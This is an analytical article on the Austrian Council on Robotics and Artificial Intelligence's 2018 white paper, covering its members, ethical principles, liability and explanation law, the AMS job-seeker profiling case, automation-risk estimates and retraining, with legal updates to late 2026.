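# The Austrian Council on Robotics and Artificial Intelligence's 2018 white paper

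## The council and how its white paper came about

*Die Zukunft Österreichs mit Robotik und Künstlicher Intelligenz positiv gestalten* ("Shaping Austria's future positively with robotics and artificial intelligence") is a white paper by the Austrian Council on Robotics and Artificial Intelligence (Österreichischer Rat für Robotik und Künstliche Intelligenz, ACRAI). Austria's Federal Ministry for Transport, Innovation and Technology (BMVIT) set up the council in 2017 as an advisory body. Its nine members wrote for the minister, but also offered their non-binding recommendations to politics, business, research and society at large. The white paper came out in Vienna in November 2018 and was the council's first written statement. The members hoped it would start work on a national strategy for robotics and AI, which Austria then lacked.

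### One council, two ministers

The technology ministry, led by the Social Democrat Jörg Leichtfried, first presented the council in August 2017 at the European Forum Alpbach, a yearly conference of politicians, scientists and business people in a Tyrolean village. On 24 August Leichtfried took part in a plenary session there, *The robots are coming. Be (not) afraid!*, with two members of the council, Sabine Köszegi and Martina Mara, and the sociologist Oliver Nachtwey. The organisers announced it with questions more political than technical, including who decides where robots will replace people and whether Austria would suffer as a business location if it resisted. On the same day TU Wien, Vienna's technical university, reported that its professor Andreas Kugi had joined the council.

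*Die Roboter kommen!*, an article in the Austrian business magazine Die Macher, put the council's budget at one million euros without giving the period it covered. The white paper contains no accounts against which to check this figure. According to the same article, Mara's appointment was unpaid and for four years. If the other members served on the same terms, the money presumably went to meetings, studies and staff.

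BMVIT's *Akzeptanz von Robotern*, the fact sheet that introduced the council's members, also reported a survey by the polling institute SORA. SORA interviewed a representative sample of 1,000 people aged 16 and over, half by telephone and half online. The table adds together the two favourable answers to some of the questions, and likewise the two unfavourable ones. Only the 547 employed respondents answered the questions about their own work.

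| Statement or question | Favourable or agreeing | Unfavourable or disagreeing | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria needs a comprehensive strategy on robots | 67% | 25% | 8% |
| The law should settle at which workplaces robots may replace people | 67% | 27% | 6% |
| A robot could do large parts of my job (employed only) | 27% | 69% | 4% |
| Feelings about robots in the household | 61% | 30% | 9% |
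| Feelings about robots at work (employed only) | 36% | 54% | 9% |
| Would let a robot support them while walking | 69% | 28% | 3% |
| Would let a robot operate on them | 22% | 74% | 4% |

Two thirds of respondents agreed strongly or fairly with each of the first two statements, which gave the ministry a useful argument for its new council. The demand for a law does not seem to have come mainly from people who expected to lose their own work, since only slightly more than a quarter of employed respondents thought a robot could take over much of it. Most respondents were enthusiastic or confident about a robot at home, but most of the employed felt worried or angry about one at work. The 67% support for a strategy is weaker evidence than it looks because respondents reacted to a ready-made statement, and the published questions did not cover what a strategy should contain or what people would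 give up for it.

The council formally constituted itself on 24 October 2017. On 18 December, a government under Sebastian Kurz replaced that of the Social Democrat Christian Kern, and Norbert Hofer of the right-wing Freedom Party took over the technology ministry from Leichtfried, the council's founder. Hofer kept the council going. Its mandate did not have to be rewritten, because it required the council to report to whoever was federal minister at the time. During Austria's EU presidency in 2018, The European Files published an article announcing a "whitebook" from the group for that autumn.

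The white paper was presented on the morning of 22 November. Speaking that afternoon in the National Council, the lower house of parliament, Hofer (2018) mentioned the presentation and said the council mattered because many ethical and social questions needed answers. Hofer asked which jobs would survive, and what would become of driving schools once cars needed no steering wheel, which the minister expected in the early 2030s. Hofer also raised the data collected by voice assistants in the home and the use of facial recognition in Chinese railway stations, and wanted Austria to set limits on the latter. When the minister said a robot in nursing could never replace human empathy, some of the opposition Social Democrats joined the two governing parties in applauding. These concerns were close to those on the programme at Alpbach under Leichtfried. Although the change of government had brought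 in a minister from a different party, the case for the council had changed little. Die Presse (2018) reported that the cabinet decided the following week to have a federal AI strategy drawn up.

### Mandate and members

The council printed its mandate at the front of the white paper. The members had to identify and discuss the opportunities, risks and challenges of robots, autonomous systems and AI, and to turn their conclusions into regular recommendations to the minister. The mandate listed four subjects for these:

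- economic conditions that promote innovation, let Austria exploit the potential of the technologies and keep its industry competitive;
- legal conditions that make robots and AI safe for people and society and that comply with EU law;
- measures to recognise possible dangers and disadvantages in time, and to cushion or prevent them;
- public activities that inform people about the technologies and respond responsibly to their fears.

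The council was formally meant to create a strategic framework for the ministry's own activities, which covered transport, infrastructure and technology. But any detailed discussion of dangers to workers or gaps in the law also involved the responsibilities of other departments. The members therefore wrote that their recommendations "necessarily" addressed every ministry concerned. This was sensible as analysis, but the minister who received their advice could carry out only part of it. The members also sought cooperation with related bodies such as the national bioethics commission and the council on autonomous driving.

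Three of the nine members came from engineering and computing. Matthias Scheutz, the deputy chair, was an Austrian-trained cognitive and computer scientist who directed a laboratory for human-robot interaction at Tufts University in Massachusetts. Kugi headed the automation and control institute at TU Wien and was the inventor or co-inventor of 93 patents, by the ministry's count. Corinna Engelhardt-Nowitzki led the industrial engineering department at the University of Applied Sciences Technikum Wien.

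Four others studied how such machines affect people and institutions. Köszegi, the chair, was professor of labour science and organisation at TU Wien. Mara was a researcher at the Ars Electronica Futurelab in Linz when the ministry appointed her. By the time of the white paper, she held a chair in robopsychology, the study of how people experience robots, at Johannes Kepler University, also in Linz. Mark Coeckelbergh taught the philosophy of media and technology at the University of Vienna. Erich Schweighofer, a lawyer and specialist in legal informatics at the same university, had worked for the European Commission for five years.

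The remaining two represented organised interests. Sylvia Kuba ran the work on digitalisation at the Vienna Chamber of Labour, the statutory body that represents employees. Franz Höller was chief technology officer of KEBA, an automation company in Linz. In August 2017 the ministry had named eight people and promised that the Federation of Austrian Industries would also send an expert. Höller evidently filled that place, as he was the only company executive on the final list.

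The council justified the two seats by the deep changes it expected in the economy and the world of work. Mara told Die Macher that she found it promising to bring engineers, lawyers, social scientists and philosophers together with industry and labour, because earlier discussions had often neglected the social and ethical side.

The arrangement's effect on the text can only be inferred, since the white paper contains no dissenting opinion and no record of how the members reached agreement. The bibliographic record lists all nine as editors (Köszegi, Scheutz and colleagues, 2018). If each of them had to be able to sign every page, Kuba and Höller each had something close to a veto. The language would then probably be firm where employers and employees want the same thing, as they largely do with training, and looser where a proposal would cost one side money or limit its freedom. Promises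 to protect people would probably also be paired with promises to support competitiveness. The summary fits this pattern. It states that robots and AI must be safe and respect fundamental rights, and that Europe needs new standards where existing ones fall short, but that these must not hold back innovation. The two language versions differ on this last point. In German the new standards should have no inhibiting effect at all, whereas in the English summary they should avoid "unnecessarily inhibiting innovation", which leaves room for justified restrictions. The text does not show whether the members disagreed over the word "unnecessarily".

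Two council members, Köszegi and Coeckelbergh, also belonged to the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the European Commission. *policy advising*, a page on Coeckelbergh's website, lists the philosopher's membership of that group as 2018 to 2020 and of the Austrian council as 2017 to 2021. In the white paper, the council recommended that those working on Austria's strategy keep in close contact with the group. The overlap gave the council an early view of European thinking. It may also help explain why the members so often wanted European rules rather than Austrian ones, although a small country inside the single market had other good reasons to want them.

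### Plan and terms

The white paper is 56 pages long. It begins with an introduction, followed by chapters on the council's ethical commitments, on definitions and the state of research, and on social and ethical challenges, where the members set out five principles for a strategy. The longest chapter covers fields of action, and a short final chapter covers the strategy process.

Two schemes organise the proposals. In the summary, the council arranged them under three "cornerstones":

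- **Smart governance** means that all Austrians should benefit from the technologies and that citizens and affected groups should help to make the strategy.
- **Smart innovation** stands for a well-aimed policy on research, development and investment, with particular regard to the small and medium-sized firms that dominate the Austrian economy.
- **Smart regulation** is the attempt to give companies legal certainty and people safety, if possible without slowing the technology down.

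The longest chapter is divided differently, into four fields of action: technology, research and the economy; work and qualification; society and law; and public awareness and communication. These fields do not match the cornerstones. Retraining for employees belongs to the field of work, but the summary lists it under smart innovation. Citizen participation, which the members discussed under public awareness, moved to smart governance. The members conceded that the fields overlap too much to separate cleanly. Of the summary's twelve recommendations, five concern governance, five innovation and two regulation. The imbalance reflects how far the council had got by late 2018. It could be fairly specific about how to organise a strategy and try out new applications, but on law it mostly asked for a review and for tools to certify and audit the technology.

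The council defined robots as machines that carry out tasks partly or wholly on their own. Software had given many of them the cognitive abilities to process sensor data, model their surroundings, plan towards goals, make decisions, act on them and improve through machine learning. The council called such machines "autonomous cognitive systems", a term it supported with definitions from a 2002 EU research programme and a 2015 US Department of Defense planning document. The term covers factory robots that work beside people, self-driving cars, powered exoskeletons and medical robots, as well as software agents with no body.

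The council chose one broad term for robotics and AI because the two are hard to separate under the Commission's definition of AI, which the members quoted at length. That definition covers any system that analyses its environment and acts with some autonomy to reach a goal, whether it exists only as software or is built into a machine. The technology was also changing fast enough to blur any line within a few years, so the members left finer distinctions to be made case by case. The drawback is that the term puts a program for judging loan applications in the same category as a factory robot arm, though they can harm people in quite different ways. Outside the pages on definitions, the members mostly wrote "robotics and AI" instead.

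The same chapter briefly describes three kinds of system. Knowledge-based systems hold explicit, symbolic statements about the world and reason from them. Data-based systems, such as deep neural networks, acquire implicit knowledge during a long training phase that requires plenty of good data. Hybrid systems combine the two. The members judged that machines could beat people at narrow, well-defined tasks but that human-like general intelligence was out of reach with the methods known in 2018.

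The council was wary of longer-term forecasts. It cited analyses of AI predictions made between 1950 and 2012, which found that experts disagreed with one another, were not demonstrably more accurate than laypeople, and tended to predict the breakthrough 15 to 25 years from the time of writing. The council took this as a warning against rash forecasts that stir up fear and unjustified scepticism. The record supports the broader lesson that if experts cannot predict the pace of AI, a reassuring forecast deserves as little trust as an alarming one. The members came close to this point when they called long-term prediction difficult because innovation was moving at unprecedented speed.

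The council drew on the European Commission's *Künstliche Intelligenz für Europa* ("Artificial Intelligence for Europe") for the aims of a national strategy. The Commission had published this plan for a common approach to AI on 25 April 2018, two weeks after Austria and 23 other member states promised to cooperate on AI. Much of the Commission's concern was economic. It put private investment in AI in 2016 at roughly 2.4 to 3.2 billion euros in Europe, against 6.5 to 9.7 billion in Asia and 12.1 to 18.6 billion in North America. The Commission set three aims. The first was to strengthen the EU's technological and industrial capacity and spread AI through the whole economy, including the public sector. The second was to prepare for social and economic change by modernising education, supporting people through shifts in the labour market and adapting social security. The third was to create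 an ethical and legal framework in keeping with the EU's values and its Charter of Fundamental Rights, beginning with guidance on the existing rules for product liability.

The council wrote that Austria could adopt these aims "ohne Einschränkung" (without reservation). The white paper's introduction lists them as four bullet points, with the spread of AI through the economy as a separate point. The closing chapter lists three aims again and leaves out the spread of AI. Nothing in the text suggests that the members meant anything by the omission.

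Because the council adopted all of the European Commission's aims, it did not have to debate what Austria should want from AI and could focus on how to achieve it. This also made the white paper easier to fit into European plans, since the Commission intended to agree a coordinated plan with the member states by the end of 2018. Two of the council's cornerstones, innovation and regulation, closely match aims the Commission had already set. Smart governance matches none of the Commission's three aims, and the council made most of its own contribution there, by advising on how a small country should develop a strategy.

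## Ethical principles, legal responsibility and liability

### The five principles

The council asked politicians to build a strategy on five principles: respect for the European Union's ethical values, safe technology, human responsibility for what machines do, attention to social and ecological consequences, and a broad public debate on the basic questions. All of these ideas already existed. The members started from human rights, as set out in treaties and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and added fairness, solidarity, democratic participation and non-discrimination. They also used *Ethically Aligned Design*, an initiative of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional engineering association that also writes technical standards. They combined it with "responsible innovation", the idea that developers should consider social effects from the earliest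 stages and involve the people affected while the design can still change.

These sources differ in legal force. A court can enforce the Charter against a member state that is applying EU law, whereas a company can ignore the IEEE's advice without legal consequences. The council did not rank the principles for cases where they conflict. For example, it endorsed both safety and privacy, but a camera that detects falls in a nursing home makes residents safer and reduces their privacy.

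The council's definition of safety included both the mechanical safety of machines and their protection against hackers. The members also wanted people to feel safe around robots. This could make people less safe, since they may trust a reassuring machine more than they should. On social consequences, the members ruled out discrimination and any technology that forces people to adapt to it in undignified ways. They said much less about ecology, hoping that robots and AI would save resources but not discussing the energy the machines themselves use.

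### Transparency "as far as technically possible"

The most concrete demand under the first principle was that AI systems should be transparent and their decisions traceable. The council called this a clear recommendation, but only as far as it was technically possible and helped to protect users and others affected. A highlighted summary beside the text leaves out both conditions.

The council mentioned two tools that experts were discussing, one of which was the "ethical black box". Like an aircraft's flight recorder, it would store information for later review, in this case all information about a system's algorithms and its decision rules on ethical questions. The council cited UNI Global Union, an international trade union federation, for the idea. After an accident, investigators could look up what a robot had sensed and which rule had determined its next action. This suits knowledge-based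 systems, which have explicit rules, but a deep neural network has no such list of rules to store. Recording the network's inputs, outputs and software version helps to reconstruct the accident but does not explain the decision.

Counterfactual explanations avoid this problem. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what would have had to be different for them to get another result. Suppose a bank's program refuses a loan to someone who earns 24,000 euros a year. The explanation might be that it would have approved the loan at 29,000. To find this figure, software leaves the bank's model f unchanged and searches for an altered applicant x′ who is as close as possible to the real applicant x but receives the desired result y′. It does so by minimising

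λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where d measures how much the applicant's details have changed, and a larger λ forces the result closer to the target. Nobody has to understand or publish the inner workings of the model. The applicant learns what might help next time. But a single explanation of this kind does not reveal whether the model treats women worse than men, and the search may turn up useless answers, such as being ten years younger.

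If counterfactuals work even on systems that nobody can otherwise explain, technical impossibility is a weaker excuse than the council's first condition suggests. The condition also creates a bad incentive, because the recommendation requires less of developers whose systems are harder to interpret. The council could instead have recommended that nobody use an unexplainable system for certain decisions about people.

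### Moral responsibility and built-in safeguards

The council considered the moral status of robots unclear and asked whether a machine could, in practice, be both able and entitled to make ethical decisions. It gave the examples of a self-driving car that might run a stop sign to avoid being hit from behind, and one that might have to choose between the lives of its passengers and those of other road users. The council concluded that machines neither can nor should bear moral responsibility, so it must remain with people. It added that autonomous machines still need ethical controls, and that developers should build algorithms for ethical behaviour into the machine's architecture.

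The council's recommendations that a machine should behave ethically and that it should not be answerable for its behaviour are compatible, because controlling behaviour is different from answering for it. Others can blame a responsible person and demand reasons or compensation from them. A safeguard can work without being answerable in any of these ways. The emergency brake of a lift, for example, stops the cabin from falling, but nobody thinks the brake has a duty to the passengers. A rule that stops a robot from lifting a patient who says no is more complicated, but people still chose, programmed and tested it, and building it in gives them more to answer for.

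There is also a practical reason to keep responsibility with people. The council reported research in which people saw intentions in robots, trusted them and even lied for them. If people are also inclined to blame robots, manufacturers can easily deflect criticism onto the machines. This supports the claim that machines should not bear responsibility, even if they could.

The argument is less helpful when a safeguard fails. The developer may have written the rule about unwilling patients badly, or the nursing home may have switched it off to save time. Both are avoidable mistakes. But the rule may also have worked as intended and put a confused patient's refusal above an urgent medical need. The dispute is then about a value judgement, and the council did not say whether the engineer, the home or the legislator should make it. With a machine that learns, perhaps nobody could have foreseen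 the failure, and it seems unfair to blame people for what they could not foresee. The council wanted responsibility to be clearly divided among developers, manufacturers, operators, users and customers, but did not propose how to divide it. Liability law can avoid part of the problem because it can make someone pay compensation without blaming anyone.

### Who pays when a care robot injures a patient

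The council referred to an article by the jurist Georg Borges in a German law journal for its overview of legal problems. It cited no section of an Austrian statute on liability. The members assumed that robots would reduce errors and accidents overall, and saw little need to change the principles of tort law, the law of compensation for harm, but they wanted more specific rules and standards for using robots. Under the law of 2018, a machine's error could not itself be unlawful. The members argued that even when a robot acts autonomously, the law has to attribute unlawful conduct to a person, who may be the keeper (whoever operates the machine on their own account), the owner, the user or the manufacturer.

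Suppose a nursing home in Graz buys a robot that lifts patients out of bed. Its camera software mistakes a folded blanket for the patient's arm, the grip slips, and the patient breaks a hip. The nurse followed the manual, and the home had the robot serviced on time.

In 2018 the nurse would have owed damages only if at fault, and was not. The patient would have had a stronger claim against the home because of their contract. The home was liable for the fault of its staff and would have had to prove that it had been careful, but its service records would probably have been enough. Some lawyers might have treated the robot like an assistant whose mistakes count as the home's own, though no statute provided for this. Austria also had strict liability (*Gefährdungshaftung*), under which the keeper of something dangerous pays for the harm it causes even without being at fault. But the main statute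 covered railways and motor vehicles, and a slow lifting robot would hardly have counted as comparably dangerous.

That left the manufacturer. Under the Product Liability Act of 1988, which JUSLINE's *§ 1 PHG Haftung* reproduces as it stood in 2017, a company that makes and markets a defective product, or imports it into the European Economic Area, is liable if the defect injures someone. The patient would not have had to prove carelessness, but would have had to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the injury, when most of the evidence was in the manufacturer's software. The manufacturer could have avoided liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available when it sold the robot. If the home had bought the camera software separately, its supplier might have argued that software was not a product at all.

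The council's suggestions would have changed the patient's position as follows.

| Suggestion | How firm it was | Effect for the patient |
|---|---|---|
| More specific rules and standards for robots | The council's general approach | Fault would be easier to prove if the home or manufacturer had broken one of them |
| Stricter maintenance duties | "Conceivable" | None, unless the new duties included a check that the home had not made |
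| More strict liability | "Conceivable" | The home would probably have to pay, even without fault or a defect |
| More product liability | "Conceivable" | Unclear, because the council did not say what should change |
| New rules on duties of care in criminal law | The council saw a need for regulation | No compensation in itself, but possibly a prosecution |
| Legal personality for robots | Not a priority, to be pursued later | None, unless someone gave the robot money or insurance |

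Strict liability would have helped this patient most and cost operators most. The council did not say which robots strict liability should cover or whether keepers should have to insure themselves.

The council's members expected autonomous systems to reduce users' duties under criminal law and increase those of manufacturers and keepers. They feared that in some cases nobody would be criminally responsible. To address this, they suggested *Verbandsverantwortlichkeit*, the criminal responsibility of organisations, which they translated as "shared responsibility". They did not mention that Austria had had a statute on this since 2006. The statute covers only some of these cases, because a prosecutor must still connect the offence to a manager or employee who failed to take proper care.

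The council also avoided a dispute over legal personality. It cited both a European Parliament resolution of February 2017 on civil law and robotics and a preparatory study by the jurist Nathalie Nevejans. Parliament had asked the Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" in the long run, but Nevejans had advised against it. The members sensibly put rules for the use of robots first. A robot with legal personality could pay the patient only with money that someone else had provided, so the law would still have to decide who should provide it.

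### Liability law in December 2026

EU law has since gone further than the council on product liability, although there is no evidence that the white paper influenced it. The European Union's *Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the Product Liability Directive of 1985, and member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. Januschewsky (2026) explained to small Austrian firms in *Neue Produkthaftung* that software now counts as a product, including AI and cloud programs. A faulty update or a missing security update can make manufacturers liable for as long as they control the software. The council had listed maintenance and product liability as separate options, but the directive in effect makes software upkeep part of the manufacturer's liability.

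In the example, the supplier of the camera software could no longer argue that it had not sold a product. heise online's *Update for liability law* noted that under the German version, it will not matter whether a physical part or a line of code was at fault. The new rules on evidence would probably help the patient more. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or its causal role where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. On the manufacturers' side, BVMed (2026), the German medical technology association, warned of a marked rise in mass claims, which it attributed partly to easier collective lawsuits and outside funding for litigation.

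Austria is unlikely to meet the deadline. The justice ministry's draft for a new Product Liability Act reached parliament on 23 October 2026 and the consultation closed on 12 November, but Januschewsky found no government bill on parliament's website by 4 December. Germany passed its law on 8 October. The National Council's last regular sitting of 2026 is on 11 December, two days after the deadline, and parliament's preview of that day, APA-OTS's *Parlament* (2026), does not highlight a product liability bill. Until Austria passes the law, the Act of 1988 stays in force. A directive does not by itself create duties for private companies, although Austrian courts must interpret existing law in line with it where the wording allows. The draft covers only products that come onto the market or into service after 8 December 2026, so a robot sold in 2018 would remain under the old rules anyway.

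Claims against the nursing home have changed less. In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI liability directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that the defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and did so later that year. Austria has therefore kept its general principles of tort law, as the council wanted, but it has no European rules that would make them easier to apply to AI.

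### Certification

In its legal analysis, the council's firmest recommendation was to develop tools at European level for certifying and auditing robots and AI. It wrote that someone had to check whether the decisions of autonomous systems complied with legal and ethical standards. It did not say who should issue certificates, or whether a machine that continues to learn would need a new one. The council knew that testing could be difficult, and in its chapter on technology it described how a sticker on a stop sign can prevent a neural network from recognising the sign. It also wrote that researchers still had to work out how far to specify and verify a robot's behaviour before its release.

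The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes close to what the council asked for. It sorts AI systems by risk and requires providers to show that high-risk systems meet its requirements before selling them. Providers that follow official European standards are presumed to comply, but most of these standards do not exist yet. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission requested them in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management.

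The missing standards were one reason for delaying the high-risk rules. The amending regulation, dated 8 July 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), also changed the Machinery Regulation. This had succeeded the Machinery Directive, which the council had thought might need adapting. The high-risk rules for a list of sensitive uses will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices, from 2 August 2028 (European Parliament Research). A care robot could therefore reach the market almost ten years after the white paper without having to meet them. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argued that the EU had only given itself more time. Raposo's main complaint was that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but patients have more reason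 to worry about the delay.

### The right to an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, had applied for six months when the white paper came out. It generally forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. There are exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. Austria made further use of the last exception in September 2026, when the National Council created a legal basis for fully automated decisions in administrative procedures, according to APA-OTS's *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026).

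The council read the GDPR as granting a right to explanation and transparency, but not a right to see the algorithm. Its claim about explanation was bold, because lawyers still disagreed about whether the GDPR contained a right to have an individual decision explained. Wachter, for example, argued that it did not. The council also proposed European-level discussions on suitable instruments for increasing transparency.

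The EU Court of Justice clarified the right to an explanation of automated decisions on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because an automated credit check found the customer insufficiently creditworthy. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell customers how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is very close to a counterfactual explanation. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests.

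The council's interpretation has therefore held up, since people have no general right to see the algorithm. But the judgment also suggests that disclosing the algorithm was the wrong test of transparency, because most people could do nothing with it.

### Predictions about people and the AMS case

The council considered forecasts about individuals the greatest ethical danger of predictive software. Such forecasts depend heavily on the quality of the training data, and often nobody can reconstruct how the software weighted each factor. It may therefore repeat old prejudices against particular groups. The council's named examples, all American, were courts that estimated whether offenders would reoffend and the recruitment software HireVue and HiredScore. It also mentioned decisions on insurance and small loans. The AI Act's list of sensitive uses now includes all of these in some form, although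 for insurance it covers only life and health policies. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the 2026 amendments widened the legal basis for processing personal data to look for bias.

Austria had its own example in October 2018, when the public employment service (Arbeitsmarktservice, AMS) drew criticism for a statistical model that sorted job seekers into three groups by their chances of finding work. The service meant to concentrate its more expensive support on the middle group. In a published version of the model, being a woman lowered the score, and women with caring responsibilities lost further points. The AMS replied that the model reflected disadvantages in the labour market and did not create them, and that its counsellors would make the final decision. This defence does not answer the council's concern, because an accurate forecast of discrimination can still do harm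 if it determines who gets help, and a counsellor with little time may simply follow the score.

The white paper does not mention the AMS model. The council last checked its online sources on 1 October, so it may have finished most of the text before the dispute began. But the paper came out seven weeks later, and an Austrian public body was planning the kind of forecast the council had warned about.

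In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority prohibited use of the system from January 2021, when the AMS had planned to launch it nationwide. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban in December 2020, and the authority appealed. In December 2023 the Supreme Administrative Court set that judgment aside and sent the case back to the lower court to establish how strongly the score determined what counsellors did, because a score that largely decides the outcome can itself count as an automated decision under the GDPR. The nationwide launch never took place.

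## Jobs, education and research funding

### How many jobs were at risk

The council called work a central field of action because robots and AI were beginning to perform complex mental tasks that only people had done before. It did not claim to know how many jobs would be lost. *Künstliche Intelligenz* (Scherk, Pöchhacker-Tröscher and Wagner, 2017), a dossier for the technology ministry, reported a survey in which about half of the AI experts expected AI to create more jobs than it replaced, and the other half expected the opposite.

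Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University produced the best-known alarming estimate, that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. The council thought this too high, objecting that such models treat each occupation as a whole, although a machine can usually take over only some of its tasks. The members gave more weight to lower estimates of 9% for Austria, from the Institute for Advanced Studies (IHS) in Vienna, and 14% from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

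The 9% figure comes from *Digitalisierung der Arbeit* (Nagl, Titelbach and Valkova, 2017), which also explains Frey and Osborne's method. Experts labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not. A statistical model then extrapolated to 632 others, using nine abilities that machines were thought to lack, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. Each occupation received a probability of automation, and everyone in an occupation above 70% counted as at high risk.

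Nagl and colleagues kept these probabilities but added data from PIAAC, an international survey that asked adults what they did at work. They used the American responses to estimate how particular tasks were related to the probabilities, then applied the result to each Austrian respondent. People in the same occupation could therefore get different scores if their tasks differed, such as a clerk who enters invoices all day and one who negotiates with suppliers.

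An earlier estimate by Jeremy Bowles, which treated whole occupations as automatable, had put 54% of Austrian workers at high risk, while Nagl and colleagues arrived at 9.0%, or about 360,000 people. The council's objection was therefore sound, but the 9% depended heavily on the limit chosen for high risk. Most Austrian workers scored between 40% and 65%, not far below the limit of 70%. With a limit of 60%, the share at high risk would have risen to 39.5%, or nearly 1.6 million people. Nagl and colleagues themselves called the risk classes somewhat arbitrary.

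The council cited only the IHS (2017) press release, which does not mention this calculation. The council also wrote that IHS forecast the automation of 9% of jobs, but IHS had described these jobs as at risk. IHS thought a noticeable effect on total employment was unlikely because new jobs would appear at the same time.

The council took the OECD's figures from Nedelkoska and Quintini (2018), who covered 32 countries in *Automation, skills use and training*. According to IZA World of Labor (2018), an online publication on labour economics, they estimated that 14% of jobs had a probability of automation above 70%, and another 32% had a probability between 50% and 70%. The council reported both numbers correctly, but a highlighted summary in the white paper put the share of jobs at risk "between 9% and 14%", which wrongly combined a 9% figure for Austria and a 14% international average into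 one range. The OECD (2019) later estimated in *The Future of Work* that 16.6% of Austrian jobs were at high risk and another 29.7% were likely to change significantly. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) had already published a figure of 12% for Austria in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*.

| Estimate | Country | Method | Jobs at high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | United States | Whole occupations | 47% |
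| Bowles | Austria | Whole occupations | 54% |
| Nagl and colleagues | Austria | Workers' own tasks | 9% |
| Arntz and colleagues | Austria | Workers' own tasks | 12% |
| OECD | Austria | Individual jobs | 16.6% |
| Nedelkoska and Quintini | Average of 32 countries | Individual jobs | 14% |

The three lower figures for Austria all use the same survey from 2011 and 2012, so the gap between 9% and 16.6%, about 300,000 jobs, comes from differences in method, not from changes in Austrian workplaces. Such estimates also go out of date quickly. *Substitution potential of occupations* (Dengler and Matthes, 2018) found that the share of German employees in highly replaceable occupations rose from 15% in 2013 to 25% in 2016, as technology changed faster than the occupations did.

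### What machines would find hard

The Austrian and OECD estimates correct Frey and Osborne's treatment of occupations but keep their judgement, from the early 2010s, about which abilities machines lack, a weakness that the council's objection did not address. In IHS's published results, 30% of unskilled workers and 19% of craft workers were at high risk, but fewer than 1% of managers and nobody in the academic professions. Gerlinde Titelbach, who co-wrote the study, said that digitalisation would hardly affect occupations requiring creativity, social intelligence and flexibility.

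The council had mixed views on which jobs would be easiest to automate. In its chapter on work, it expected machines to take over simple physical jobs in particular, but it also wrote that AI was reaching knowledge workers and that the automation of clerical work in banks and retail was already well advanced. In the chapter on technology, it thought that tasks requiring dexterity and a sensitive touch would usually be harder to automate than tasks for software alone.

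The warning about knowledge work has held up better. Language models now write software, draft contracts and prove theorems, while robots that can clean a hotel room are still rare. An estimate that puts no academics at high risk is out of date, whatever threshold is used for high risk. Lawyers and programmers may still keep their jobs, because the studies measured what machines could do, not what employers would decide. Austria had more people in work in 2024 than in 2018. But Martin Kocher, then director of IHS, was speaking of the next 10 to 20 years, so the institute's forecast can't be fully tested until 2037.

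The council's view that known techniques could not produce general intelligence, the ability to understand and solve new kinds of problems, has held up less well. In 2017, Google researchers had already published the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. A single such model can now tackle unfamiliar problems in law, medicine, programming and mathematics. People still disagree about whether to call this general intelligence, but AI systems are no longer limited to very specific abilities, as the council described them. Much of this change came from using a known technique to build larger models and training them on more data.

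The council had warned that experts predicted the future of AI no better than lay people, and this warning applied to this judgement too. The council did not name the analyses behind the warning, but the wording closely follows the title of a 2014 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. Scherk and colleagues had told the ministry that the expected date of human-level AI kept moving further away, but that some experts thought it possible by about 2045.

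### The retraining chart

The council reproduced figures from the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2018* to show how much retraining employees would need. The Forum had asked employers what they expected between 2018 and 2022.

| Retraining needed | Share of employees |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| Less than one month | 13% |
| One to three months | 12% |
| Three to six months | 10% |
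| Six to twelve months | 9% |
| More than one year | 10% |

Altogether, 54% of employees would need some retraining, including 19% who would need more than six months. These totals match the Forum's own summary, although its wording is confusing. The Forum wrote that 54% would need "significant" retraining and that "of these" about 35% would need up to six months, but the 35% is a share of all employees. "Significant" also overstates a course that lasts less than a month. Most companies can organise a two-week course themselves. Retraining the 19% is harder because somebody may have to pay for both the training and the employees' living costs.

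The Forum received 313 responses, mainly from heads of human resources. Their companies employed more than 15 million people in total, and almost half had more than 10,000 employees each. The regional analysis covered 20 economies, including Germany and Switzerland but not Austria, so the results were not a forecast for Austria. The council nevertheless concluded that Austria, too, urgently needed retraining. That was plausible, but the chart could not show how much retraining the country needed, especially in the small and medium-sized firms that the council wanted politicians to consider.

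The council quoted the Forum's report but left out the finding that would have been most useful to an Austrian minister. Only 33% of companies planned to prioritise training for employees whose jobs were most at risk, compared with 41% for high performers and 54% for employees in key roles. The OECD later described a related problem in Austria, where four in ten adults took part in training but low-skilled and older people were much less likely to do so. Both gaps were particularly large by international standards. If employers neglect the people most likely to lose their jobs, there is a good case for publicly funding their training, and the council could have used the Forum's figures to make it.

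### Training, women in technology and precarious work

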